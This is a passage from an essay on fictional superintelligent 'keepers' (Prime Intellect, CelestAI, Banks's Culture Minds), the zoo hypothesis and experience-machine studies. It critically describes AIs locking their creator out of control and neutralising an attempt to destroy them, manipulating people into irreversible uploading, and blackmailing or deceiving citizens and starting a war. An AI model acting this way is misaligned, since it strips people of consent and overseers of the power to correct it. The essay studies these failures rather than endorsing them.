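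In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015), the biologist João Pedro de Magalhães proposes using ordinary television and radio to invite any aliens watching Earth to make contact. Many stations would broadcast the invitation, in several languages. It would say that humans know they may be under observation, would like to talk, and may need help to survive. Critics of sending messages into space fear that they could attract hostile aliens. De Magalhães answers that anyone already watching Earth knows where it is, and that his message would travel no further than existing broadcasts. The SETI Institute notes that supporters of messaging aliens have also used the zoo hypothesis to justify it.

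A reply would settle the matter, but De Magalhães lists three possible explanations for silence: nobody is there, the message did not get through, or the aliens received it and chose to ignore it. He points out that ignoring an explicit request would change the aliens' moral position from not interfering to refusing to help.

### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch reviewed the proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox and kept only two. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding. They called this choice "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing" and thought that, with enough exploration, humanity might be able to decide between the two within half a century.

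The argument for the zoo hypothesis works by eliminating other explanations. Most of these, such as the idea that aliens destroy themselves or lose interest in travel, work only if every civilisation behaves the same way. The zoo hypothesis also requires this, but it includes a policy that could make them do so, which is a modest advantage because somebody has to enforce the policy.

Crawford returned to the choice in June 2026, and he now leans towards "nothing". He starts with an optimistic estimate that one civilisation arises in the Galaxy each year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would then exist at any moment, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light-years away, so the silence would be no surprise. But about 10 billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, and none of them took over the Earth. Crawford sees no reason why so many would all follow the same rule.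 He concludes that the optimistic figures are probably wrong, most likely because life, intelligence or technology seldom evolves.

He also describes a test that might work even on keepers who hide. Any civilisation that travels in space produces debris. Light from its star would push the smallest specks into interstellar space, and some would drift into the Solar System. A quarantine might not stop them, so lunar soil could contain micron-sized grains of odd alloys. Crawford calls them Arkhipov particles, after the astronomer who first proposed looking for such debris. Finding some would show that other civilisations had existed, though they might have died out long ago and never hidden from anyone. Finding none after a careful search would support the view that spacefaring civilisations have always been rare. It would also count against the zoo hypothesis, unless keepers able to conceal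 whole inhabited worlds could also remove the debris.

Other recent writers reject the choice. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) groups the celestial zoo with the "rather extreme" explanations and prefers the most mundane one that physics allows. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a small inactive probe could easily go unnoticed, but that hidden aliens can explain the silence only if every old civilisation stays undetectable and avoids using resources on a large scale. It considers it simpler to suppose that no such civilisation has yet reached this part of the Galaxy. This is probably the better explanation, because it requires only an accident of timing rather than a policy that nobody has broken.

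### What a keeper who stays away assumes

*The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* distinguishes a zoo, an enclosure whose inmates cannot leave and whose keepers can watch them at will, from a wildlife preserve. Ball used both terms, and nobody knows which fits better, because humans have never tried to travel far enough to find out whether anyone would stop them. Clarke's Overlords also left most human affairs alone, and people did not learn that they were confined until they asked to go to the stars.

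Even a keeper that never touches its subjects has much power over them. It decides who else may talk to them and what they can learn about the universe, and it can change its mind. Humans in Ball's zoo would therefore live under domination, as the citizens of Asimov's world do, although nothing in their daily lives would reveal it. They would also suffer whatever harm the keeper chose not to prevent. Williamson's humanoids take away knitting needles to prevent a pricked finger, while Ball's watchers would have done nothing to stop the Black Death. The watchers could argue that helping would have ended the independence they meant to protect, but the people who died had not agreed to that exchange. A keeper could at least help in secret, as Stapledon's Symbiotics do.

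A keeper that stays away must think humans are worth leaving alone. Ball reasoned that if someone out there could "squash us like a bug" and has not, then humans are either more valuable to him alive or not much trouble. Humans would be much safer in the first case. A keeper that values the natural development of other species has a reason to protect humans from its rivals and tolerate some inconvenience, while one that merely finds them no trouble would stop sparing them as soon as they became a nuisance. Humans could not tell which kind of keeper they had from centuries of being left undisturbed.

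The keeper must also be able to leave humanity alone without giving up much. Stapledon's Symbiotics had scores of planetary systems and could build artificial worlds, so they "could well afford" to leave a few planets as museum pieces. Such a power would lose very little by sparing a single planet but far more by hiding from it, because it would also have to leave the surrounding stars looking natural and either give up large engineering projects or disguise their waste heat. A superior power that valued human life but had other uses for the Galaxy would probably spare the Earth and let people watch the rest of the sky change. The lack of visible alien activity is therefore poor evidence for a benevolent keeper, and equally poor support for the hope that an AI might spare humans in case a stronger power is watching.

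## Perfect care in simulated worlds: Prime Intellect and CelestAI

The watchers in Ball's zoo would let a plague run its course to protect human independence. In two stories that first reached a wide audience free online, a computer instead cures everyone, grants nearly every wish, and moves people into a simulated world where it can look after them completely. Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 but didn't put it online until 2002. "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by a writer known as Iceman, is fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*.

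### From one patient to the whole universe

Williams's computer, Prime Intellect, runs on Asimov's Three Laws, so it must not let a human come to harm through inaction. Its programmer, Lawrence, built it with a chip company's experimental processors, which communicate faster than light. When Prime Intellect works out how they do this, it discovers that it can also move and rearrange matter.

Lawrence sees the danger and tries to add three rules. Prime Intellect accepts that altering a person without permission and reading a person's mind to predict behaviour both count as harm. It rejects the third rule, against manipulating a person's surroundings without permission, because it is already at work in a nearby hospital. Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has widespread cancer, is dying there of a morphine overdose. She cannot give permission, but Prime Intellect restarts her heart and removes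 her tumours because its rules treat death as the most serious harm.

In Williams's telling, everything else follows from Prime Intellect's care for this one patient. It needs more computing power to treat her, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon. It then reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is dying of old age, as everyone else will unless it acts. By the time an official orders a nuclear strike on it, it has turned all the radioactive material on Earth into harmless atoms. Lawrence might have stopped it earlier by cutting the power, but he couldn't bring himself to destroy what he had made. Later, in what people call the Change, Prime Intellect replaces the physical universe with a simulation, Cyberspace, which stores only what matters to humans.

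### What people lose in Cyberspace

Nearly six hundred years later, people can have any body and surroundings they like. Caroline is young again and has become a Death Jockey, one of a group who arrange painful deaths for themselves as a sport. They make contracts under which Prime Intellect ignores their pleas until the moment of death. It then restores them, since it will never let anyone stay dead.

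In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel, Williams explains why his characters are miserable. He writes that "fun and happiness are states, but life is a process", and that people enjoy solving a puzzle because finishing it changes them. He had met card counters who had mastered blackjack so thoroughly that they could barely hide their boredom while tens of thousands of dollars changed hands each hour. The people of Cyberspace have mastered everything in this way, because Prime Intellect will do everything for them.

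The novel contains a good counterexample. Lawrence lives on a small artificial planet and makes visitors pass a survival test to reach him. Caroline spends 86 days on a derelict spaceship, where she builds an outrigger canoe, and then 186 days rowing and sailing to his island. The work absorbs her, although Lawrence invented the obstacles and Prime Intellect could have delivered her in an instant. Artificial difficulties could probably absorb other people too. Williams could reply that the journey mattered to Caroline only because she wanted to confront the man responsible for her world, and that most people in Cyberspace have no such goal.

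In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Lawrence, the AI's creator, tells Caroline that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death. The novel mainly follows the discontented, so a reader who takes Caroline as typical will get a much darker impression of Cyberspace than a survey of its inhabitants might give.

A worse loss comes from Lawrence's attempt to protect people's minds. Prime Intellect is forbidden to work out what a neuron does, but it must obey a person who tells it to stimulate a particular one. Some people find the right neurons by trial and error, turn their own pleasure up to the maximum and never do anything again. One of them is AnneMarie, a nurse who had stolen Caroline's painkillers. Caroline took revenge by luring her into a death contract with no time limit, which Prime Intellect honoured because AnneMarie had agreed to it.

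### How the story ends

Caroline seeks out Lawrence because she has learned that Prime Intellect shut down about four hundred alien worlds at the time of the Change. Lawrence's definition of "human" excluded aliens, so Prime Intellect gave their lives no weight, and even a very small risk that they might someday threaten people was enough reason to act. Lawrence regrets this but cannot help, because Prime Intellect has locked him out of its controls and only lets him observe.

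Lawrence can look at the ratio of the harm an action would cause to the harm of not taking it. Prime Intellect must act when this ratio falls below one. Lawrence displays the ratio for reversing the Change, and the novel's climax is an argument that lowers it.

| What happens | Ratio for reversing the Change |
|---|---|
| Before AnneMarie's collapse | 37 |
| Just after it | about 12 |
| When Caroline first sees the number | 4.6 |
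| She declares that she has not been human since the Change | 3.8 |
| She adds that people like AnneMarie can never be human again | 3.2 |
| She warns that more people will fall into the same trap | 2.8 |
| She argues that everybody eventually will | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the Change will kill more people than it saved | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks Prime Intellect to find his own pleasure centres | 0.999 |

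Caroline's argument relies on the meaning of "human", which Prime Intellect has never managed to define, rather than on new facts. People in Cyberspace turn into animals or give up having bodies, so it can no longer identify humans by their DNA. According to Lawrence, it has fallen back on a nearly circular definition, in which a human is whatever began in a human body and still gives it desires to satisfy. It is doubtful that AnneMarie meets that definition, and if she no longer does, Prime Intellect has let a human die.

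Her claim that everybody will eventually succumb is plausible, but it assumes that the risk of succumbing doesn't fall too quickly over time. Suppose each person has a constant one in 10,000 chance each year of falling into permanent self-stimulation. After 590 years, 94 per cent would still be free of it, but after 10,000 years only 37 per cent would be, and after 100,000 years about one person in 22,000. With any constant risk, everyone would eventually succumb. But people who have resisted for 10,000 years probably have little interest in self-stimulation, and if their yearly risk falls fast enough, some of them will never succumb.

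The conflict breaks Prime Intellect. Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people and nothing made by humans. They have children and try to restart the human race, and they die of old age. They are happier than before, but they have ended a whole society without consulting anybody in it, even though Caroline had hated Prime Intellect for deciding everyone's future on its own.

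Williams leaves open whether any of this is real. He suggests in his essay that Prime Intellect may have survived and given the pair an unsafe world because it had learned that people need one. If so, Caroline won her freedom only inside another simulation, and the unsafe world of the final chapter is the best care the computer has yet provided.

### Consent by persuasion

According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, Iceman's "Friendship Is Optimal" begins when the toy company Hasbro commissions an online *My Little Pony* game from a studio run by Hanna, a leading AI researcher. She builds CelestAI, an AI in the form of the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI concludes that the best way to do this is to scan people's brains and run their minds inside the game.

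Each uploaded person becomes a pony in a world that CelestAI has designed for them, with companions created to suit them. CelestAI aims to satisfy people's values, which include more than pleasure. Someone who values discovery gets hard problems to solve, and someone who enjoys winning friends slowly has to spend time winning them. This avoids most of Williams's complaint about Cyberspace, because CelestAI supplies difficulty along with everything else.

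CelestAI is not allowed to upload anyone without their consent. It respects every refusal, unlike Nikanj in Butler's *Dawn*, who hears Joseph refuse and carries on. But CelestAI is free to ask again and to change the circumstances in which it asks. TV Tropes observes that CelestAI knows human psychology so well, and has so much influence in the world, that it could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. The site gives the example of Lars, whom CelestAI manipulates into uploading.

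CelestAI can ask again after every refusal, and it needs a person to agree to uploading only once. Suppose it talks to a reluctant man once a week and has a one per cent chance of persuading him each time. After five years, or 260 conversations, the chance that he has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.99^260, or about 93 per cent. The chance would be higher if CelestAI learned from each failure. Human law limits the damage from this sort of pressure by giving buyers a cooling-off period in which they can cancel, but an upload can't be undone.

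CelestAI also benefits from its earlier successes. In *Always Say No*, a sequel by another fan author, Defoloce, most people have already uploaded and civilisation has almost collapsed. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* entry on that story, CelestAI recruits a former soldier, Greg, to help it reach more of the people who remain. Nobody has threatened them, but their neighbours, doctors and employers have gone, so staying is far harder than it was when CelestAI first offered to upload them.

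Whether this still counts as consent depends on what consent is for. If it is meant to ensure that people get what they value, CelestAI can claim to know what that is better than they do. But if it is meant to let people decide for themselves, a procedure that nearly always ends in yes no longer does that. A patient can rely on a surgeon's explanation partly because the surgeon will accept a no and go on to the next patient, whereas CelestAI wants a yes from everyone and has unlimited time to get it.

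### A goal that is nearly right

The ponies are the obviously silly part of Hanna's goal. Plenty of people would rather not have hooves, but CelestAI is so good at its job that they end up with lives they enjoy. The word "humans" looks harmless, but Hanna had to define it, and CelestAI treats anything outside the definition as raw material. After turning the Earth into computers, it spreads through space and does the same to other planets. A question raised on TV Tropes is what worlds with intelligent life must have gone through.

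So the mistake that readers notice first does very little harm, and nobody who benefits from the goal would notice the serious one. No uploaded pony would complain about what happens to the aliens, and a test of CelestAI on human subjects would have gone very well. In Williams's novel, the same omission leads to the loss of four hundred worlds, whose inhabitants outnumbered humanity at the time. A goal can therefore suit everyone its designer had in mind and still be wrong for most of the beings it affects.

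Williams blames the disaster in his novel partly on a different flaw. He calls Prime Intellect "under-engineered" because its goals consist of people's immediate desires, with no ethical system above them. CelestAI improves on this by looking past what people ask for to what they value, but this also makes it more dangerous to bargain with. Prime Intellect mostly waits for orders, whereas CelestAI has a reason to create situations in which people will ask for what it already wants to give.

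A better definition of "human" would have spared the aliens, but as with Sledge's directive, it would have been safer to keep the goal correctable. On the first day, Lawrence lost the ability to correct it.

### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people should want a life like this. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person floated in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, customers with little imagination can choose from a library of suggestions. Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that people want to do things, not just experience doing them, which would refute *hedonism*, the view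 that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself.

Felipe De Brigard suspected in 2010 that people might be refusing because of *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever life they already have, so he reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger turns up on a Saturday morning, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people care about reality above all, they should say yes.

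Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent of participants preferred to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent did when they would wake as a millionaire in Monaco. The samples were small, with 24 students for each version according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the true figure for Monaco could easily be anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent.

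Rowland points out that De Brigard's design is also biased, because it makes the machine the familiar option. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked people to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland then ran a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers later again asked people about themselves, and varied what had happened to their families and friends.

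| Study | The choice | Sample | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in, or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, first study | Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, first study | Advise Boris, who enjoys the machine more | 82 | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, who is equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |
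| Weijers, later study | Enter a more enjoyable machine alone | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, later study | The same, after family and friends have entered machines of their own | 101 | 68% |

### Do people object to unreality or to change?

They seem to object to both, and they will give up either for a better life. In Rowland's study, 73 of 81 people told Boris to choose reality when he gave up nothing by doing so, and seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant. Reality evidently matters to people, but the study can't show how much, since people will take a free extra even if they barely care about it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this the freebie problem and think it makes such comparisons unsuitable for the purpose.

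Resistance to change also explains some of the responses, but less than De Brigard's result suggests. Weijers's slides divide the rise of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's offer and the case of Boris into three parts: 16 points from removing distractions from the story, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and 12 from making neither life the familiar one. Status quo bias in the narrow sense therefore explains less than a third of the rise. De Brigard (2025) still argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that such biases undermine Nozick's conclusion, and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

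Some of what looks like bias is also loyalty. In Weijers's later study, the share willing to enter the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when their families and friends had already gone in. The machine offered only imitations of these people in both versions, so the company inside was no better, but participants had lost a reason to stay out. They may also have found the machine more respectable because people they trusted had chosen it. A person who refuses to leave a spouse for a machine doesn't necessarily have a view about unreality or an irrational fear of the new.

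Going by these results, a keeper like CelestAI could expect most people to refuse a strange offer at first, more to accept as their friends disappeared, and their descendants not to want to leave the only world they had known. In the first of his two later surveys, Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to plug in. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for the number of tests, and the link did not appear in the second survey. If it is real, a keeper could persuade more people by making the offer when they felt depressed.

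All of these figures come from students or online volunteers answering a hypothetical question. The objection that such a life is fake is also weaker against the two fictional worlds than against Nozick's tank. People in Cyberspace know where they are and can meet one another, so their friendships are real. A pony's companions may be conscious too, even though CelestAI created them to suit that pony.

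### Are these good outcomes?

Some readers want to live in the simulated world of "Friendship Is Optimal", and TV Tropes notes that people have had to be told the story is meant as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. A post also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the science fiction setting Eldraeverse, calls humanity "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with what most amateur builders of a godlike AI would get, since most people survive as recognisable versions of themselves and have their values satisfied. The post still favours tighter rules on consent.

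The readers have a strong case if the alternative is extinction, or even the world as it is. Caroline was dying in pain before Prime Intellect found her, and millions of people in her position would accept its terms without any manipulation. It would be odd to tell them they are better off with cancer because it is real. And if there were no life beyond Earth, the worst thing either computer does would never happen.

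People may not survive being uploaded, though. If scanning a brain and running the result only produces a copy, CelestAI has killed everyone it was meant to serve and replaced them with contented ponies. The ponies could not settle the question, because a perfect copy would remember agreeing to the upload and would sincerely report having survived it. A keeper with a nearly correct goal might therefore upload people based on a mistaken theory of personal identity, and none of the copies would report the mistake.

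Even if uploading works, CelestAI judges on people's behalf that Equestria is "good for the people inside", and nobody can check this from outside. With the resources of whole planets, CelestAI could easily test it by building a few towns on Earth, giving a human body to any pony who asked, and seeing how many chose to stay after a year. Many ponies would probably go back to Equestria, and their return would be much better evidence for the readers' view than their contentment is. But CelestAI has no reason to run the experiment, because its goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies, and life in a town on Earth wouldn't do that.

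## The Culture: citizens or pets of benevolent machines

CelestAI and Prime Intellect each rule alone, with a goal that a programmer wrote and nobody can now change. The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks imagined a gentler arrangement called the Culture, a civilisation that many superintelligent machines share with trillions of people. He wrote novels and stories about it from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012).

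Banks told Roberts (2014) that he first needed the Culture to employ a mercenary character who had to be on the side of the good guys somehow. It grew into the place he thought humans might reach once they had dealt with all their stupidities. Readers still disagree about whether it is a utopia. Nussbaum (2018), in *A Political History of the Future*, calls it the most anarchically free society imaginable and points out that AIs govern it.

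### How the Culture works

Banks (1994) described the Culture's background in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that Ken MacLeod posted online for him. Seven or eight humanoid species formed the Culture about 9,000 years ago, and it now has some thirty trillion people, none of them from Earth.

The most powerful AIs, called Minds, run the starships and the largest habitats. Drones are smaller robots, many about as intelligent as a person. Most people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity and a day of roughly 24 hours. The Mind at an Orbital's Hub usually runs its factories, transport, communications and library. Machines too simple to be conscious do the unpleasant work, and everything is free. People live for three and a half to four centuries, can change sex at will over about a year, and have glands that release drugs on command.

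The Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a robot that follows them for life to stop them from killing again. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, observes that a society with such drones no longer needs a criminal justice system, and so loses one of its main reasons for having a state.

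Anyone can call a referendum on any subject, and every human or machine it affects has one vote. A Hub Mind therefore has the same single vote as each of the billions of people on its Orbital. But it usually carries out the decision, and it runs the network on which people argue and vote, so they could hardly check the count without its help. Votes matter less on a starship, though Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their passengers suggest a detour to see a supernova.

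People can also leave the Culture. They lose access to its technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, makes sure they don't arrive in their new home with too great an advantage. In Banks's novella "The State of the Art" (1989), a man named Linter visits Earth in 1977 and decides to stay. His ship thinks no worse of him and removes his bodily enhancements at his request, whereas Williamson's humanoids would have treated his wish to stay as an illness and cured it. Linter later dies in a street robbery in New York.

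Whole communities have left too. Before the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that voted against war declared itself neutral, and much of this Peace faction never came back. It kept its technology because its Minds left with it. A person who leaves the Culture can live alone without its technology or comfortably among other Minds, but Banks describes no way to live as well as Culture people do without Minds.

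### Why the Minds keep people they do not need

Banks wrote that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", because the ship doesn't need them. A Mind can do any useful human work better, with one early exception. In *Consider Phlebas*, a young woman named Fal is one of thirty or forty people, out of eighteen trillion, who can sometimes predict events as well as a Mind can.

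Part of Banks's answer is that the Culture's AIs design new AIs to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts. Banks argued that such a machine would not want to fill the galaxy with copies of itself, because a uniform universe would bore it. His argument has the same gap as Musk's case for a curious AI, since the list of what AIs are designed to want doesn't include the welfare of humans. He wrote only that it was "quite possible" that AIs would agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that the design of their software might make this more likely.

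Keeping people also takes very few resources. By Banks's figures, an Orbital can hold about 50 billion people, and a planet the size of Earth contains enough matter for 1,500 Orbitals. The Culture's thirty trillion people would fit on 600 Orbitals, which would use less than half of that matter. In a galaxy with billions of planets, even a slight fondness for humans would be enough for a Mind to provide for them.

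*Look to Windward* (2000) adds that AIs built without any of their makers' character soon "sublime", leaving the physical universe for a higher form of existence. The Minds that stay have some attachment to the civilisation they came from. Nobody in the Culture has to deal with an indifferent superintelligence because Banks gave such machines somewhere else to go. A real AI that was indifferent to people would have to stay in the same universe, and might have a use for the matter people live on.

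### The case that people live well

Banks had no doubt that he would want to live in the Culture, which he called "my secular heaven" in an answer that The New Atlantis quotes. In *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, Spufford (2013) takes it as a serious attempt to imagine a life beyond necessity, where needless suffering has ended and only unavoidable sorrow is left.

The Minds also show very little paternalism. Fal breaks her leg climbing a mountain and lies in pain for a day. People in *Look to Windward* ride rafts down rivers of lava, and some of them refuse to keep a mind backup that would let them survive an accident. The safety rules of Williamson's humanoids would forbid both the climbing and the rafting.

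Banks thought that people's freedom would help the Culture detect its own failings. If life were better for one sex, people would change to it until the imbalance became obvious. If most people chose to spend their time drugged, everyone would know that something was wrong with reality. Observing what people do is a better test than asking them whether they are happy, but somebody still has to want to fix the problem, and in the Culture that would usually be the Minds.

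Heath is more critical, arguing that once nobody has to work, everything people do becomes a hobby, which can't give their lives meaning because it would make no difference if they stopped. In his view, people who can change their body, sex and skills at will also lose the fixed circumstances that help them decide what to do with their lives. Banks partly agreed, telling Roberts that people in the Culture create art for their own enjoyment, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better.

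Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on how AI could improve the world. He thinks it is a mistake to believe a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He may be right, as chess has stayed popular long after computers became unbeatable. But Heath worries about whether people are needed. A mediocre nurse knows her patients would suffer if she stayed home, while nobody in the Culture has work that others depend on in this way. Amodei also expects people to find most of their meaning in relationships. This is a better answer because friends need each other, but it would be weaker if a Mind could be a better friend than a human.

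The Culture justifies itself through Contact, an organisation that secretly or openly steers less advanced civilisations towards kinder ways of living. Few people work for Contact, but it lets the rest feel that their society is useful. Heath thinks the Culture reproduces this way, turning every civilisation it meets into another copy of itself, much like the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb other species by force. On this reading, the Culture succeeds because it appeals to human tastes, but that appeal doesn't make it good for people.

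The Culture's appeal is still better evidence than the contentment of an altered patient or an uploaded pony. People in the Culture know about other ways of life and can leave for one, and most of them stay. The evidence would be stronger if the Minds hadn't designed the language its people grow up speaking.

### The case that people are pets

Mowshowitz, the writer on AI who quoted Musk's remark about Labradors, called the Culture "a disastrous scenario, although obviously many other scenarios are far worse". Readers of his newsletter, thezvi, argued about this in 2026. One, who likes the novels, said the humans are beloved pets because they have no way to hold a Mind accountable. Another replied that airline passengers gladly give a pilot complete control over their lives. The first reader pointed out that a pilot has control for only a few hours, and that the police and courts will deal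 with her if she abuses it.

The comparison with a pilot fails for this reason. The defender's other reply, that worrying about abuse rejects the premise that the Minds are benevolent, is harder to answer. The novels can help, because they include several Minds that behave badly, or at least high-handedly.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Gurgeh is one of the Culture's best game players. A malicious drone named Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him cheat in a match against a girl, records him accepting, and blackmails him into travelling for Contact to the cruel Empire of Azad, where an enormously complicated game decides who rules. He beats the emperor, who dies when a Culture drone deflects a shot, and the empire collapses. Gurgeh learns only afterwards that the Minds had sent him to bring it down. Banks tells the reader on the last page that Mawhrin-Skel and the helpful drone that accompanied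 Gurgeh were the same machine.

The Minds could have told Gurgeh the plan and asked for his help. They may have thought he would refuse, or that he would play worse if he knew what was at stake. Asimov's Machines manipulate people for similar reasons, and the result here is probably good, since the empire tortured people for entertainment. But the episode shows that benevolent Minds will blackmail one of their own citizens if the cause is good enough. They can also arrange his circumstances so that he chooses what they want, without touching his brain.

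In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks one of the Culture's strongest taboos by reading people's minds without permission. It looks for those guilty of atrocities and torments them with what it finds. The other Minds disapprove, so they call it "Meatfucker" and avoid it. A violent human would get a slap-drone, a machine that follows offenders to stop them from reoffending. Banks wrote that AIs with antisocial personalities must choose between redesign, a more limited role and supervised exile, but nobody forces the *Grey Area* to make that choice.

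In Iain M. Banks's *Excession*, a few Minds conspire to trick the Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty, into seizing some of the Culture's warships, to give the Culture an excuse to conquer and reform the Affront. No human voted for this war. Other Minds become suspicious, and a ship called the *Sleeper Service*, which has secretly built a huge fleet of its own, stops the Affront.

The *Sleeper Service* also wants to reconcile two humans, because it feels partly responsible for their unhappiness. Dajeil, who lives on board, has stayed pregnant for the forty years since she and her lover parted. In return for its help in the crisis, the ship demands that other Minds deliver the lover, and they lure him there with a false mission. Like a kind owner putting two quarrelling cats in the same room, the ship arranges a meeting that neither of them chose, though it lets them decide whether to talk.

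The Hub Mind in *Look to Windward* is a more sympathetic case. It was once a warship and is haunted by the people it killed in the Idiran War. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes its remark that Minds are "close to gods, and on the far side". When it decides to die, it first makes sure that another Mind will take over the Orbital, so nobody there is harmed. People in the Culture may also choose death, and it would be hard to insist that a Mind go on living. But tens of billions of people get a new ruler, and Banks describes no vote on the choice.

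People in the Culture decide for themselves whether to have children, where to live and when to die. An owner makes all of these decisions for a dog, so "pets" is too strong a word for their daily lives. But they have about as little influence as a dog over war, who runs their world and what the Minds are secretly planning. The Culture therefore combines almost no paternalism with almost complete domination, which is why readers who care about different things can disagree so strongly about it.

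### A liberal utopia

In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the literary scholar Alan Jacobs argued that the Culture's philosophy is liberalism on the largest possible scale. Individuals can live however they like, and the society wants to extend that freedom to everyone else, by force if necessary. But all the power belongs to the Minds, who watch over people to keep them content, although anyone can ask for privacy.

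Jacobs pays particular attention to Marain, the language that Minds invented to shape how people think. When Gurgeh spends too long speaking the language of Azad, his drone notices that his personality is changing. Banks told Roberts that Marain was meant to be free of cultural bias but also to encourage clear and even humane thinking, which he admitted made it "not really culturally neutral at all". Parents choose their children's first language too, but they don't design it to produce the opinions they want.

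The Minds have less success with people who don't speak Marain. Before the events of *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly promotes equality among the Chelgrians, who live under a strict caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Jacobs suspects that the Minds can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs, but not others. He may be right, though people who have everything they want are also easier to predict than people with centuries of grievances. Banks told Roberts simply that the Culture got it wrong, felt horrified, admitted it, and added the result to the statistics it uses to plan interventions.

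Contact can treat whole peoples as data in peacetime too. In "The State of the Art", the agent Sma wants the Culture to intervene to help Earth, but the Minds decide to leave it alone as a control group to compare with the worlds they change. Sma can protest, but the people on Earth don't know that anyone has discussed them. Using Earth as a control group is close to the laboratory version of Ball's zoo hypothesis.

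Jacobs concludes that "Utopia requires enemies", because a society without struggles at home will always need to create them abroad. The novels are weak evidence for this, since Banks needed conflict for his plots and could find it most easily where the Culture meets outsiders. Contact, which handles those meetings, is a small part of the society, and a novel about the rest might have little plot.

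The critic Paul Graham Raven is rereading all of Banks's science fiction in the light of Jacobs's essay, a project he announced in *cultural critique commencing* in November 2026. He had long wondered how both left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates could admire the Culture, and he took from Jacobs the answer that both groups are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to think. They may also admire different parts of the Culture, such as the absence of money and rich people for a socialist and the machines for an executive.

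### Who checks the Minds?

Banks never explained how the Minds became benevolent. His essay describes the Culture's founding as difficult and troubled, but says the story is too complicated to tell there. Sixteen years later, he told Roberts that he had never worked the history out. The novels start thousands of years after people took the greatest risk, building the first AIs more capable than themselves.

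Banks also left open why the Minds stay benevolent. AIs have designed other AIs for nearly all of the Culture's history, so even small errors could have accumulated over the generations. The Minds presumably try to pass on their values accurately, since they would want their successors to share them. But accurate copying would also preserve any mistake in those values, and no human could understand a Mind well enough to find it.

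The remaining protection for people is that there are many Minds, which can restrain one another. Suppose there are 1,000 Minds, and each has a one per cent chance of turning against people in a given century. If these chances are independent, about ten Minds will turn each century, and the other 990 can stop them. If instead all 1,000 share a hidden flaw that has a one per cent chance each century of turning them all at once, the average number that turn is still ten, but if they do turn, no Mind is left to help. Over 9,000 years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 60 per cent.

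The Culture's Minds are probably somewhere between these two cases. They have very different personalities, and in *Excession* some of them find out what the conspirators are doing. But they design one another and share the same general aims. A flaw in those aims could spread to all of them, including the ships most likely to notice it.

Rivalry among the Minds also protects people only when some Mind takes their side. It works against the conspirators because other Minds object to the war, but no Mind in *The Player of Games* tries to stop the plan to use Gurgeh. A human could call a referendum on using people this way, but would first have to learn about it, and the Minds would have to accept the result. They might well accept it, since they seem fond of people and proud of the Culture's principles, but nothing would force them to.

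A reader on thezvi worried that the loss of control would be permanent even if the benevolence didn't last. A Mind can't fully remove this worry by being kind, even for centuries. It could do more by leaving people some power that it couldn't take back, but Banks never describes such a power.

### How technology leaders use the books

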